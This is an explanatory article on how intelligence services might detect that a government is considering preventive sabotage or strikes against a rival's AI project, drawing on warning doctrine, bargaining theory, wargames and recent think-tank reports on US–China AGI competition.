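# Warning signs that a government is considering preventive action against a rival's AI project

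## Preventive action, AI projects and the practice of warning

Preventive action is an attack, open or covert, by which a government tries to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Governments have taken such action against nuclear programmes, and some strategists now think a government might consider it against a rival's artificial intelligence (AI) project if it believed the rival would soon build systems powerful enough to change the balance between them. An AI project is the effort of a state or a company to build the most capable AI, together with the chips, data centres, power supply, models and staff behind it. A government that feared such an attack would look for signs of it beforehand. Intelligence services call this "warning", and the American services have practised it as a distinct craft since the start of the Cold War.

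Most of the argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which writers define differently. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, defines it as AI that reaches human performance on a wide variety of tasks. Karl Mueller's chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, uses a stricter definition, under which AGI must outdo people at a broad range of important tasks and be able to improve itself. Enthusiasts expect explosive growth and transformed armies soon after AGI arrives because of self-improvement, so a rival who has Mueller's kind of AGI in mind has more to fear.

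### Prevention and preemption

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a nuclear reactor near Baghdad, because Israel's government believed the reactor would in time give Iraq the material for a bomb. Iraq was not about to attack, and the raid has become a standard example of preventive action. A preemptive attack, by contrast, is launched in the belief that the rival is about to strike. The usual example is Israel's attack on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, while Egyptian troops were massed in Sinai, although historians still dispute whether Egypt meant to attack.

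The political scientist Jack Levy includes prevention among strategies based on "better-now-than-later logic", and links it to the commitment problem, a rising state's inability to promise credibly that it will not use its future strength. Preemption follows a weaker form of the same logic, over hours or days. The law and custom of war treat the two very differently. *Striking First* (Nichols, 2009) argues that states have always accepted preemptive war as a response to a dire and clear threat, but have traditionally regarded preventive war as unwise and even immoral. Governments therefore have a reason to call a preventive attack preemptive. The George W. Bush administration did much to blur the distinction in 2002, when it spoke of "preemptive measures" against adversaries suspected of developing nuclear, biological or chemical arms. An official's choice of word is thus weak evidence of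 which kind of attack the official has in mind.

For predicting an attack, its trigger matters more than whether it is called preemptive or preventive. A preemptive attacker reacts to something the other side is doing now, such as moving troops, and has to hurry, whereas a preventive attacker reacts to a forecast. The preventive attacker can therefore choose when to attack, waiting for good weather or a distracted opponent, and can cancel if the forecast changes. Mueller applies this to AI, arguing that stability depends less on how fast a country is really approaching AGI than on what leaders elsewhere believe about its progress.

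Mueller's definition of a preventive attack is deliberately loose. It covers armed force and "associated means, such as cyberattacks", but leaves out the tools of normal peaceful competition. Export controls on chips therefore fall outside it, even when they are meant to slow a rival down. An attack on data centres in a war that began over something else also falls outside it. If China and the United States fought over Taiwan, either might hit the other's AI industry to weaken its economy or force concessions. The damage could look the same as that from a preventive attack, but the signs beforehand would be quite different.

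### The parts of an AI project

Mueller lists the possible targets: laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power stations and transmission lines, factories that make products containing AI, the models themselves, and people, from researchers to investors. They differ a good deal in how easily an outsider can see them and how easily anyone can copy them.

Advanced chips come from a few factories that cost billions of dollars and take years to build. The factories are easy to see, but the chips are harder to track once they leave, because shipments are small and buyers can route them through third countries. A rival that steals a chip design still needs the machines and experienced workers to make the chips.

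Data centres and their power supply are the most visible parts of an AI project. A large data centre needs halls full of chips, cooling plant, and a substation or its own generators, and commercial satellites can photograph these during construction. The images don't show what the chips are computing, however, and a data centre that trains a frontier model (one at or near the best level so far) looks much like one that serves video or runs a bank's software. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, contrast this with nuclear technology, whose specialised infrastructure outsiders can observe. The civilian and military uses of AI are often functionally identical.

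A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. Someone with access can copy the whole file, and the owner still has the original. The owner can also keep copies in several places, so the model can survive the loss of a building. Training methods are held in code, documents and people's memories, and they spread almost as easily as weights. Outsiders usually learn that a model exists when its developer releases it or talks about it.

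Staff fall somewhere in between. Researchers publish papers, speak at conferences and change employers, so a foreign service can identify many of them. Their skill cannot be sent to another country like a file, though a rival may hire them away. The parts of a project that are easiest to see are the slowest to replace, while the model, which a frightened rival would most like to eliminate, is hidden and easy to copy.

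### From espionage to strikes

The mildest action a government can take against a rival's AI project is spying. Next is pre-positioning, which means gaining hidden access to the rival's networks for possible later use. Sabotage covertly damages the project by digital or physical means, and Mueller notes that it ranges from the explosive to the deeply subtle. An open cyberattack does damage that the victim cannot miss, such as shutting down a facility. Strikes with missiles, aircraft or drones are the most severe. Mueller also lists assassination, coercive threats and psychological warfare, which have no fixed place on this scale of severity.

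These actions differ most importantly in how destructive or outrageous they are and in how easily the victim can tell who did it. Mueller observes that nobody could bomb American AI facilities anonymously, because American sensors would track the attack and very few states could mount one. A quiet intrusion could be harder to trace, and an attacker who expects to stay hidden is hard to deter with threats of retaliation. But an attack small enough to hide may also achieve less.

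Espionage alone is not preventive action, because it benefits the thief without stopping the rival's project or weakening the rival in absolute terms. It can also give the thief a reason to want the project to succeed. Mueller describes a "fast follower" strategy in which China lets American companies do the expensive pioneering, then collects the results and uses them more effectively. Under that strategy, attacking the American project would be self-defeating. CNAS's report also treats espionage and preventive action separately. It recommends that Washington run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and, in a separate recommendation, that it prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets there first.

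In practice, victims find it hard to tell espionage from sabotage. Both require access, and an intruder found inside a company's network may have come to copy a model, to damage it later, or with no settled purpose yet.

### How intelligence services warn

Intelligence officers distinguish strategic from tactical warning. Ramsey and Boerner's *Study in Indications Methodology* describes the distinction used by analysts at the National Indications Center, the American office charged with warning of a Soviet or Chinese attack. Tactical warning came from detection devices after an attack had begun, and would have left a few hours at most. Strategic warning came earlier, from an estimate of the enemy's intentions and actions. For an attack on an AI project, tactical warning might be a missile on a radar screen or an alarm in a computer network. Signs that a government is still considering an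 attack belong to strategic warning.

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962) is the field's best-known account of why such warning fails. It defines a signal as evidence that points to an adversary's action or intention to act, and noise as the mass of irrelevant or contradictory evidence around it. Before December 1941, American codebreakers were reading Japan's most secret diplomatic messages, and naval analysts were following Japanese ships by their radio call signs. The Japanese navy changed its call signs on November 1 and again on December 1, which was itself a cause for alarm, and the analysts had not identified the new ones when the attack came on December 7. Officials had plenty of signals, but they were looking for signs of an attack somewhere else, and the signals that look clear in hindsight were mixed with many that pointed in other directions.

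The missile crisis of 1962 went better, partly because General Joseph Carroll, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, had a hypothesis to test. He had thousands of reports about Soviet activity in Cuba. Three or four of them, including one of an anti-aircraft missile site in an odd place, suggested that ballistic missiles might be going into one particular area. Carroll put that area on the route of the next reconnaissance flight, which found the missiles. Earlier, similar hypotheses about other places on the island had turned out wrong.

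Cynthia Grabo, a warning analyst in the American government for decades, described the more systematic method in *Anticipating Surprise* (2002). She distinguishes indicators from indications. An indicator is a step that an adversary should or may take in preparing for hostilities, which analysts list in advance. An indication is information that the step is actually happening. American agencies began to draw up lists of indicators in about 1948. They drew on what any attacker must logically do, the known doctrine of the country in question, and its behaviour in recent wars and crises. Grabo thought nothing could replace this last source, which is the scarcest of the three for AI. A list of indicators for attacks on AI projects therefore has to borrow from other cases, above all attacks on nuclear programmes, where governments have used or considered nearly all the same methods.

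Grabo also wrote that ticking off items on a list had never produced warning and never would. Even a major crisis will produce only a fraction of the steps on a long list, and the best collection system will observe only a fraction of those. Analysts once sorted indicators into long-range, intermediate and short-range ones, but mostly gave it up because timing varies so much. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia on August 20–21, 1968 had moved to the border in early May and waited there for more than three months, whereas the preparations to crush the Hungarian revolt in 1956 took a few days.

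No single sign is conclusive. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, an article on American military planning, describes a meeting at which officers agreed that their plan should define "unambiguous warning". Each described what an unmistakable sign of war would be, and they were still arguing after more than ninety minutes. Grabo argues that warning is a judgement of probability, which nobody can confirm until it is too late. A warning also has to reach someone who can act on it. Proctor (2024), in a monograph from the National Intelligence University, defines warning partly by its purpose, which is to prompt and enable a response. American intelligence detected Chinese troops in Korea in late October 1950, and by November 15 an interagency committee had judged a major intervention likely. But nobody halted the advance towards the Chinese border, and the Chinese offensive began eleven days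 later.

An old military rule holds that intelligence should estimate an enemy's capabilities rather than its intentions. Grabo accepted the rule for field commanders but rejected it for governments, which want to know what is going to happen. States do not usually pay for a great build-up of forces unless they expect to use it, so an extraordinary build-up is often the best single evidence of intent. German commanders who looked across the Channel in the spring of 1944 could hardly have doubted that the Allies had decided to invade. Even when intelligence reads intent correctly, however, the attack may not happen. The United States did not bomb the missile sites in Cuba because the Soviet Union, which thought an attack likely, agreed to remove the missiles.

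This inference from capability to intention works much less well for AI projects, because it depends on the build-up being large, expensive and unusual. Mueller points out that some ways of attacking AI targets need very little investment, and that most would put few of the attacker's troops at risk. The United States and China also keep long-range missiles and hacking units at all times, for other purposes. It is therefore easy to warn that either country could damage the other's AI project, but this ability is almost no evidence that it will. Analysts therefore have to rely mostly on evidence of intention: what leaders believe about the race, what they have said they would not tolerate, and what they have asked their services to prepare.

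### The United States and China in late 2026

Most public estimates still put American companies several months ahead. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen, in data running to December 2025. In 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, and placed it roughly eight months behind, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. Epoch AI also found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. DeepSeek V4 Pro is open-weight, but this is a less direct measure of the gap because it compares kinds of release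 rather than countries. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index declared the gap "effectively closed", with the top American model only 2.7% ahead in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). A small difference in scores can still take months to make up, so that figure contradicts the others less than it seems to. All these estimates rest on models that outsiders can test, so outsiders can learn little from them about what either country's laboratories have but haven't released. It is also unclear how far Beijing sees itself as running the same race. Kyle Chan, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through industry and public services, not to achieve AGI. CNAS found in August 2026 that AGI was becoming a higher priority for Beijing but was still a lower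 one than in Silicon Valley.

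## How a government could come to weigh an attack

War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments that can roughly foresee how a war would end should be able to agree on similar terms without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explains why they sometimes fail to. One reason is that governments know things about their own strength and resolve that they have an interest in hiding or exaggerating. Another is the commitment problem, in which a bargain that both sides prefer to war can collapse because one of them will have a reason to break it later.

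A state may be stronger than its rival today but expect the rival to overtake it. The rival can offer generous terms in return for being left alone for a few years while it grows. Once it has grown, it can demand new terms, and no court can force it to keep the old ones. Fearon noted that the declining state may attack even if it doesn't expect an invasion, because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, when the rival can get its way by threats alone.

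Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) traced several apparently different causes of war to this one mechanism, a large and rapid shift of power. A rising state can appease its rival only with what it can give today. If the rival stands to lose more than that in the future, no offer is big enough, even when each government knows exactly how strong the other is. Jack Levy's *Preventive War* (2011) describes leaders in the weaker position as fearing a loss of bargaining power, growing demands from the other side, and perhaps a war on worse terms. Such fears are common because power is always shifting somewhere, but preventive wars are rare, so the commitment problem can explain why a government considers an attack but is not enough to explain why one goes ahead.

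### Why promises about AI are hard to believe

In *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), Patell and Guest apply this reasoning to American AI. They consider what other governments would fear if the United States alone had systems that outperform people at most or all cognitive tasks. Some writers expect such systems to give their owner a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to get its way through every form of power and keep that position indefinitely. The extreme fear is that Washington would use this advantage to threaten another country's survival, which Patell and Guest call "trampling". A foreign government could act on that fear even though Patell and Guest think it far from clear that anyone could gain such an advantage, since its owner would have to reduce the harm from retaliation to a level it could bear.

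Washington could try to calm that fear with a public promise of restraint. Political scientists call this "tying hands", because breaking the promise would damage the United States' reputation. But the promise would be hard to believe, because the United States could gain so much by breaking it. An American government that meant to dominate its rivals could make the same promise, wait until it had the advantage, and then break it. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country benefited. Other states usually punish bad faith in later dealings, but they might not be able to punish a dominant United States.

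Intentions can also change as power grows. A Chinese leader who fully trusted the current US president would also have to trust the next one, and to believe that neither would develop new ambitions once dominance was within reach. Past conduct is a poor guide because no official has ever held that much power. Patell and Guest think adversaries may well assume the worst.

Chinese observers may not be reassured that private companies, rather than the American government, are building the most advanced models, because they don't necessarily separate the two. After AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned company DeepMind, reached superhuman strength at Go, Chinese military researchers consistently linked DeepMind's abilities to American state power, according to a study by Xiao that Patell and Guest quote. But AGI built by an American laboratory could look less threatening if Chinese leaders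 doubted Washington's ability to control and use it, a possibility Karl Mueller raises in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues.

A real adversary would probably be unsure about many things. It might doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, or that Washington would use it to trample its rivals. Each doubt reduces how much reassurance the adversary needs. It might also expect to catch up, and then the American promise would have to hold for only a few years.

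### A rule for attacking or waiting

One line of algebra captures the core of Fearon's and Powell's argument. Suppose that a declining state and a rising rival dispute a prize, such as influence over a region, and that holding all of it for the present year is worth 1 to the declining state. The declining state does better by attacking now if

D(p − q − k) > (1 − p) + c

p is the government's chance of winning a war now, and q is its chance of winning one later, after the rival has grown. D is the weight the government gives to the future. If D is 10, all the years after this one together count ten times as much as this year. k is the small extra share the rival would give up, beyond what its strength requires, to avoid a later war, because it would suffer in one too. c is the cost of a war now, in the same units as the prize.

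The rule comes from comparing the value of waiting with the value of attacking. If the declining state waits, the rival can at best hand over the whole prize this year, worth 1. After that, the declining state gets only the share it can bargain for from its weaker position, q + k. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + D(q + k). If the state attacks, it has a chance p of holding the prize both now and afterwards, but it bears the cost of the war, c, so attacking is worth p(1 + D) − c. Attacking is the better choice when this second value is larger, and rearranging the terms gives the rule. The left-hand side is the future bargaining power that the state loses by waiting. The right-hand side is the risk of losing a prize that the rival would have handed over this year, plus the cost of the war.

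The table works the rule through with invented numbers. In every row p is 0.7 and k is 0.05.

| Situation | D | q | c | Loss from waiting | Price of attacking | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small shift in power | 10 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.8 | No |
| Large shift | 10 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 | Yes |
| Large shift, ruinous war | 10 | 0.3 | 10 | 3.5 | 10.3 | No |
| Large shift, less weight on the future | 5 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.8 | No |

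The first two rows differ only in the rival's expected growth. Attacking becomes the better choice once q falls below 0.47, so a government that expects its chances to fall from 70% to 50% should wait, and one that expects them to fall to 45% should attack. One intelligence agency could easily produce both estimates in the same month.

The third row shows the effect of nuclear weapons, which make war enormously destructive but don't slow the rival's growth. With D and c both at 10, no shift in power can justify an attack, because the state would lose no more than 10 even if it fell from certain victory to certain defeat. In the last row, the state gives the future half as much weight, and that change alone is just enough to keep the peace. A leader might discount the future this way out of impatience, or because the rival's advantage looks temporary.

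### What the rule leaves out

The rule describes a war that settles the dispute permanently, but an attack on an AI project would more often only delay the rival. If the rival can rebuild in a year, a successful attack preserves one year's worth of the attacker's bargaining power, which is a small part of the total on the left-hand side.

The rule also fits covert action badly because a state whose sabotage fails may lose almost nothing if nobody finds out. The rule counts the chance of losing (1 − p) against an attack because a state that starts a war and loses it forfeits the prize. Mueller points out that when a state has little to lose by attacking, it has little reason not to try, even if its chance of success is tiny. The rule therefore understates the appeal of such sabotage, although exposure could bring losses that the saboteur did not plan for.

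*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper from the American research organisation RAND, models the choices of both sides, whereas the rule covers only one side's choice. It begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, a game in which each player does better by acting against the other whatever the other does, though both would gain from mutual restraint. Cooperation produces the most economic growth in this model, but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium, the outcome to which self-interest leads both players. The paper then adds "wonder weapons" that arrive with AGI, repeated rounds of play and the possibility of preemptive strikes, and each makes the rivalry less stable. Repeated play has this effect even though it often makes cooperation easier in such games. The model shows that a race with certain payoffs leads to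 sabotage, but it does not establish whether Washington and Beijing face those payoffs or think they do.

Within the same government, the head of a spy agency, a finance minister and a general may disagree about every term in the rule, and a leader who expects to leave office soon may care less about the distant future than the state's planners do. The rule also treats the rival's growth as fixed, although the rival could slow or abandon the project that worries its neighbour.

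### Doubt about the rival's project

Most large, rapid shifts in power come from decisions to arm, and a government can decide not to. *Known Unknowns* (2014), by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, models that decision. In their model, there would be no preventive wars if each side could see perfectly what the other was doing, because a state that knew an arms programme would bring an attack would not start one. But a state that thinks it can arm in secret may try to finish before its rival finds out, and the rival, knowing this, may attack without conclusive evidence. Debs and Monteiro also found that the more effective a preventive war would be, the more likely a government is to launch one against a state that is not arming. Their example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

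The earlier rule can also account for this doubt. Suppose the declining state expects q to fall to 0.3 if the rival's project is real and near success, and to stay at 0.7 if it is not. With D at 10 and c at 1.5, the state should attack only if it puts the chance of a real, nearly finished project above about 58%. If c is 2.5 for a war, that threshold rises to about 83%. If a milder action would work and its c is 0.5, the threshold falls to about 33%. A government could therefore rationally approve sabotage on evidence far too weak to justify a war.

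The threat of attack is a weaker deterrent against AI development than against the weapons programmes in Debs and Monteiro's model. A state that gave up advanced AI would also give up medicines, software and industrial growth, whereas it could give up a bomb without losing its economy. A government under threat therefore has much more reason to continue its AI project and hide what it can.

Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe added the question of timing in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016). In their model, a state watches a rival's nuclear programme through imperfect intelligence and keeps revising its estimate of the programme's progress. Early on it has good reason to wait, because war is expensive and the programme may yet fail. The pressure to attack grows when the state believes the programme is close to success. It can therefore start an unnecessary war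 if it overestimates the rival's progress, or let the rival finish if its estimate is too low.

Two other contributors to the volume by Kreps and colleagues disagree about how the speed of AI progress affects this danger. Sarah Kreps thinks the risk is greatest during a long period before AGI when governments know little about each other's abilities and intentions, and suggests that a faster and more open race could be more stable. Miles Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety and security. In Bas and Coe's terms, a government has more occasions to misjudge its rival if the approach to AGI is long, and less time to correct a misjudgement if it is short. Kreps's argument depends heavily on openness, because governments in a fast, secret race would still know little about each other and would have less time to correct their mistakes.

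### The beliefs that have to come together

Mueller argues that the AI race can cause a war only if it gives leaders a motive for using force and they then decide that force is a good idea despite its risks. Most discussion concentrates on the motive. To have the motive and decide to attack, a leader must believe that the coming shift in power will be large and lasting, that the rival will use its new power in hostile ways, that an attack would work, that the consequences would be bearable, and that little time remains.

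Enthusiasts for AGI give several reasons to expect a large shift. Mueller lists four capabilities that they say AGI could bring: military and cyber power that other states cannot resist, defences that would stop even a large nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating a rival's political system. A rival's defences would matter most to a nuclear-armed state, because they would remove the threat of retaliation that now makes attacking it ruinous. Brundage warns that a government that saw its deterrent was about to stop working might feel an overwhelming "imperative to strike first". Fearon, whose 1995 article set out the commitment problem, doubts that AGI would undermine deterrence in this way. He argues in his chapter of the 2025 volume that nobody could test a disarming strike or a perfect defence under real conditions, and that the defender could answer with decoys,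 random movement and other ways of delivering its warheads. If he is right, the fall from p to q is much smaller than the enthusiasts think, though a leader who believes them may still act on their estimates.

How long the shift lasts matters as much as its size. A government that expects to stay eight months behind has little to gain from a war. It has more reason to worry if it believes that the first AGI will improve itself and turn a small lead into a permanent one. According to the newsletter Import AI, a RAND paper found that preventive attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to transform both the economy and the military balance, especially if they think the change will come fast and the first country to get there will keep its lead.

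Britain does not plan to sabotage American data centres because it does not expect American hostility, even though American AGI would leave it as far behind as it would leave China. Mueller remarks that if Beijing were enthusiastic about American leadership in AI, Washington would not face the problem of a Chinese preventive attack. He calls that an ambitious hope at present, but he also criticises forecasters who predict breathtaking technical change while assuming that the rivalry will stay exactly the same.

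Whether a government believes an attack would work, and what it expects to lose by attacking, depends on the kind of attack. Crippling the American AI industry from the air would take far more than a few small strikes, and an attacker would have to consider the risk of American nuclear retaliation. Mueller thinks there must be some threshold below which an attack would run little risk of a nuclear response, but that neither side can be sure beforehand where it lies. Threats of lesser retaliation may not deter a state that is losing the race. It could accept equal damage to its own AI industry in exchange for damaging a more valuable one.

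Desperation can also make leaders more willing to attack, because they compare an attack with the future they expect if they do nothing. Japan's government went to war with the United States in 1941 because it thought the alternative was economic strangulation, even though many of its officials doubted that it could win a long war. Mueller finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the race to AGI would feel a similar desperation.

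Leaders who believe AGI is close have to decide sooner whether to use force. If they expect it in ten years, they can put off that decision while they spend, negotiate and spy, but if they expect it in six months, they cannot count on a new data centre or a treaty being ready in time.

These six beliefs are not independent. If they were, and a leader had a 70% chance of holding each, the chance of holding all six would be only 12%. But a startling demonstration by a rival laboratory could quickly persuade a leader that the shift is close and will be large and lasting. The same demonstration might also make the rival look too strong to attack, so a single event can strengthen some of the beliefs and weaken others.

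### The other things a frightened government can do

A leader who holds most of these beliefs still has several options. In *Heeding the Risks of Geopolitical Instability in a Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Mueller asks how American and Chinese leaders would respond if they thought that losing the race would gravely threaten their country and that the other side was about to win. The paper classifies the possible responses and focuses on preventive action. It uses earlier shifts of power and nuclear proliferation to identify the factors likely to decide whether leaders attack.

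Without using force, a government can put more money, electricity and data into its own project. It can also let the rival go first and copy the result, restrict the rival's supply of chips, or offer an agreement that limits both sides. Pursuing one option can undermine another. Racing harder makes offers of restraint less convincing, and sabotage that is discovered may persuade the victim that war is coming. A leader might therefore hold back from a small covert attack that seems to have few drawbacks on its own, in order to protect a negotiation, but would no longer have that reason after giving up on negotiating.

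According to Mueller, not knowing what AGI will do may make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, because leaders can imagine the worst. But it may also discourage them from taking great risks against a danger whose size and distance they can't judge. In the rule, the first effect lowers the q that a leader fears, and the second lowers the leader's confidence that this q will ever come about. Mueller does not claim to know which effect would be stronger.

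*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) also considers a state that develops AGI first and then sees others catching up. That state faces a commitment problem too, because its rivals cannot credibly promise to use AGI peacefully once they have it. It may also believe, for a short time, that it can attack with a high chance of success and little harm to itself. Burdette and Demelash think a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI is more likely than a war to prevent one, though they put the overall probability of war low. An analyst who watches only the country that is behind could therefore miss the more likely attacker.

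### What players did in simulated crises

No government has yet faced this decision over AGI, so the nearest thing to evidence about how officials would reason comes from exercises. In RAND's Day After AGI series, participants advise the American president during an invented crisis. RAND researcher Rich Girven reported in 2025 that the team had run 52 sessions, each using one of nine scenarios, with policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. The two-hour sessions had taken up more than 1,400 hours of players' time, which implies an average of thirteen or fourteen players per session. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has now run hundreds of simulations.

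*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants first read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided on a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within twelve months. They then learned that a leading American company claimed to have already achieved AGI and wanted direct government support. A simulated National Security Advisor led the discussion, staff presented possible courses of action, and the group recommended how to proceed.

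Participants often proposed ways to build faster. They favoured capital investment and looser energy regulation, and identified ways to give AI laboratories access to proprietary or even classified data. They disagreed more about steps that would help the United States in the race but could damage stability between the two countries. How seriously participants considered such steps depended on what they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain. Those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, so quick that the government would have to bypass its usual procedures.

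Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity tended to recommend speeding up the American effort or countering the Chinese one. "Countering" is a broad term that can cover both export controls and sabotage. Participants who stressed safety were more willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with Beijing. Many of the disagreements stemmed from different views of how much time was left, which depended on how each person defined AGI. So two officials could fully accept the same intelligence report and still disagree about whether the emergency had begun.

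These results fit the account of beliefs given above, but they don't prove that the beliefs caused the choices. Someone who already favours a hard line on China may be quicker to accept that AGI brings a lasting advantage. The scenario also gave participants the rival's decision, budget and deadline at the outset, which a real government might spend years trying to learn. All of the participants were advising an American president, so their choices are poor evidence of what Chinese leaders would do.

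Another game, Intelligence Rising, sets rival teams against each other. The teams usually include governments such as those of China and the United States, and some players represent technology companies. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), governments in the game that think they are falling behind sometimes turn to military action to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The game's developers reported that this concern had grown over time.

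The frequency of attacks in such a game is weak evidence of how likely they are in reality, since the designers decide how powerful the technology becomes and how quickly. A team that is about to lose may also attack because the session is nearly over and nobody has to live through the war that follows, which makes c in the rule close to zero for every player. Girven describes the aim of RAND's exercises as "not prediction but preparedness", and they can be useful for that. When different groups face the same crisis, the organisers can see which facts people ask for and which assumptions divide them. In Two Moonshots, the participants wanted the government to be able to work out quickly whether a rival's AGI would bring a lasting advantage, and they wanted to know whether the technical claims they were given were true.

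## The case for threatening or preparing preventive action

Governments might be less likely to make an aggressive bid for dominance through AI if they expect rivals to sabotage any project that looks too dangerous. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks (the director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then chief executive of the data company Scale AI) built a strategy on this idea in their paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. Superintelligence means AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They call their form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and compare it to the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the Cold War.

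The idea of attacking data centres to stop dangerous AI is older than MAIM. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, wrote that countries should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wanted force to back up a worldwide halt to AI development, whereas MAIM needs no global agreement because it relies on each state acting in its own interest.

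### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider a state whose rival is pulling ahead in AI. If the rival builds superintelligence, it can threaten the survival of every other state, or it can lose control of the system and endanger everyone, itself included. The state that is behind can feel safe only if it trusts the rival's intentions and trusts the rival's engineers to keep the system under control.

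"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that sabotage would be relatively easy, since a frontier AI project depends on large, exposed data centres and a great deal of electricity. It concludes that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) "already describes the strategic picture" for the leading AI powers, even if no government has adopted it as a policy.

The escalation ladder that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe starts with spying, then moves to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres. In dire circumstances, a state might threaten targets unrelated to AI or widen the conflict in other ways. They think strikes would probably be unnecessary. The milder options make the threat more credible, because a rival is more likely to believe a threat of cyberattack than a threat of bombing that could start a nuclear war.

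Several proposed measures are meant to keep the threat of preventive action under control. Governments would explain the escalation ladder to each other in advance, so that the victim of a limited cyberattack does not mistake it for the start of a war. They would develop better cyber weapons to have a milder option than missiles. They would build data centres far from cities, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos, so that a strike would kill fewer people. Tighter controls on chip smuggling would keep advanced AI away from regimes and groups that threats might not deter. Governments would also use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, which could show whether a data centre is part of a bid for dominance or just runs a consumer service.

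Deterrence of this kind works only while AI projects stay vulnerable. Cold War strategists had a similar worry about missile defences, because a country that could block retaliation would have less to fear from starting a war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) instead proposes making the AI ecosystem more resilient.

### Stokes's case for preparing

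Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, wrote CNAS's August 2026 report *Superpowers and AGI*. He assumes for the sake of argument that AGI is imminent or already here, and examines the choices Washington and Beijing would then face. He does not propose a system of mutual deterrence.

The report divides AGI's emergence into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it while the other does not, and both have it. A preventive strike belongs mainly to the second phase, when the state that is behind can still hope to stop the other from finishing. In the third phase, that state might try to damage a working system. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, Stokes writes that such a "laggard state" could use physical infiltration or cyberattacks, and that cyber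 sabotage "might not provoke large-scale retaliation".

According to the report, the phases might blur together if AGI does not arrive at a distinct moment or if outsiders cannot see it arrive. A government planning to act in the second phase could then discover that the third had already begun. Stokes therefore wants a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the key performance thresholds of frontier systems. Tracking inputs such as chips and electricity gives earlier warning, because a state must gather them before it can train a model, but it reveals less about the model's eventual capabilities.

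Stokes also recommends the exercise mentioned earlier, on American intervention against a Chinese AGI project. He wants the government to examine options including diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and armed force. The United States is ahead now, but he thinks China could make a surprise breakthrough, and points to its progress in robotics. At an online event on September 3, he said agencies including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures. He compared this with the nuclear age, when policymakers learned about the weapons first and worked backwards from the science to the policy.

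Stokes calls strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, in a passage that the French site Developpez.com translates. He writes that bombing would cross a major threshold in relations between the United States and China. Planners would have to weigh the risk of a general war between the two countries before choosing any target.

Another of the report's arguments weakens the case for striking early. Stokes says that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence, and could sometimes fail. If that conversion takes years, a government that comes second has time to catch up, copy the technology or negotiate. Its chance of winning a later war (q in the rule for attacking or waiting) then falls slowly, so it has less to gain from attacking now.

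The report also recommends diplomatic channels with China that would cover AGI. It notes that the two countries' leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. That month, Stokes and Remler (2026) called for talks on military AI, arguing that success would reduce the risk of a superpower conflict and that Washington would look responsible even if Beijing walked away.

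### What the headlines said

The report's executive summary recommends an exercise and does not mention strikes. The full report discusses strikes as one option if China were close to AGI or had reached it first. Coverage in the following two weeks tended to omit the exercise and the condition. The Futurism article by Wilkins kept the word "consider" in its headline, but a week later *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* (Collins, 2026) attributed that instruction to a "Former Obama Admin Official". An AI-generated entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents and hazards, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), presented a recommendation to study intervention as a proposal to bomb.

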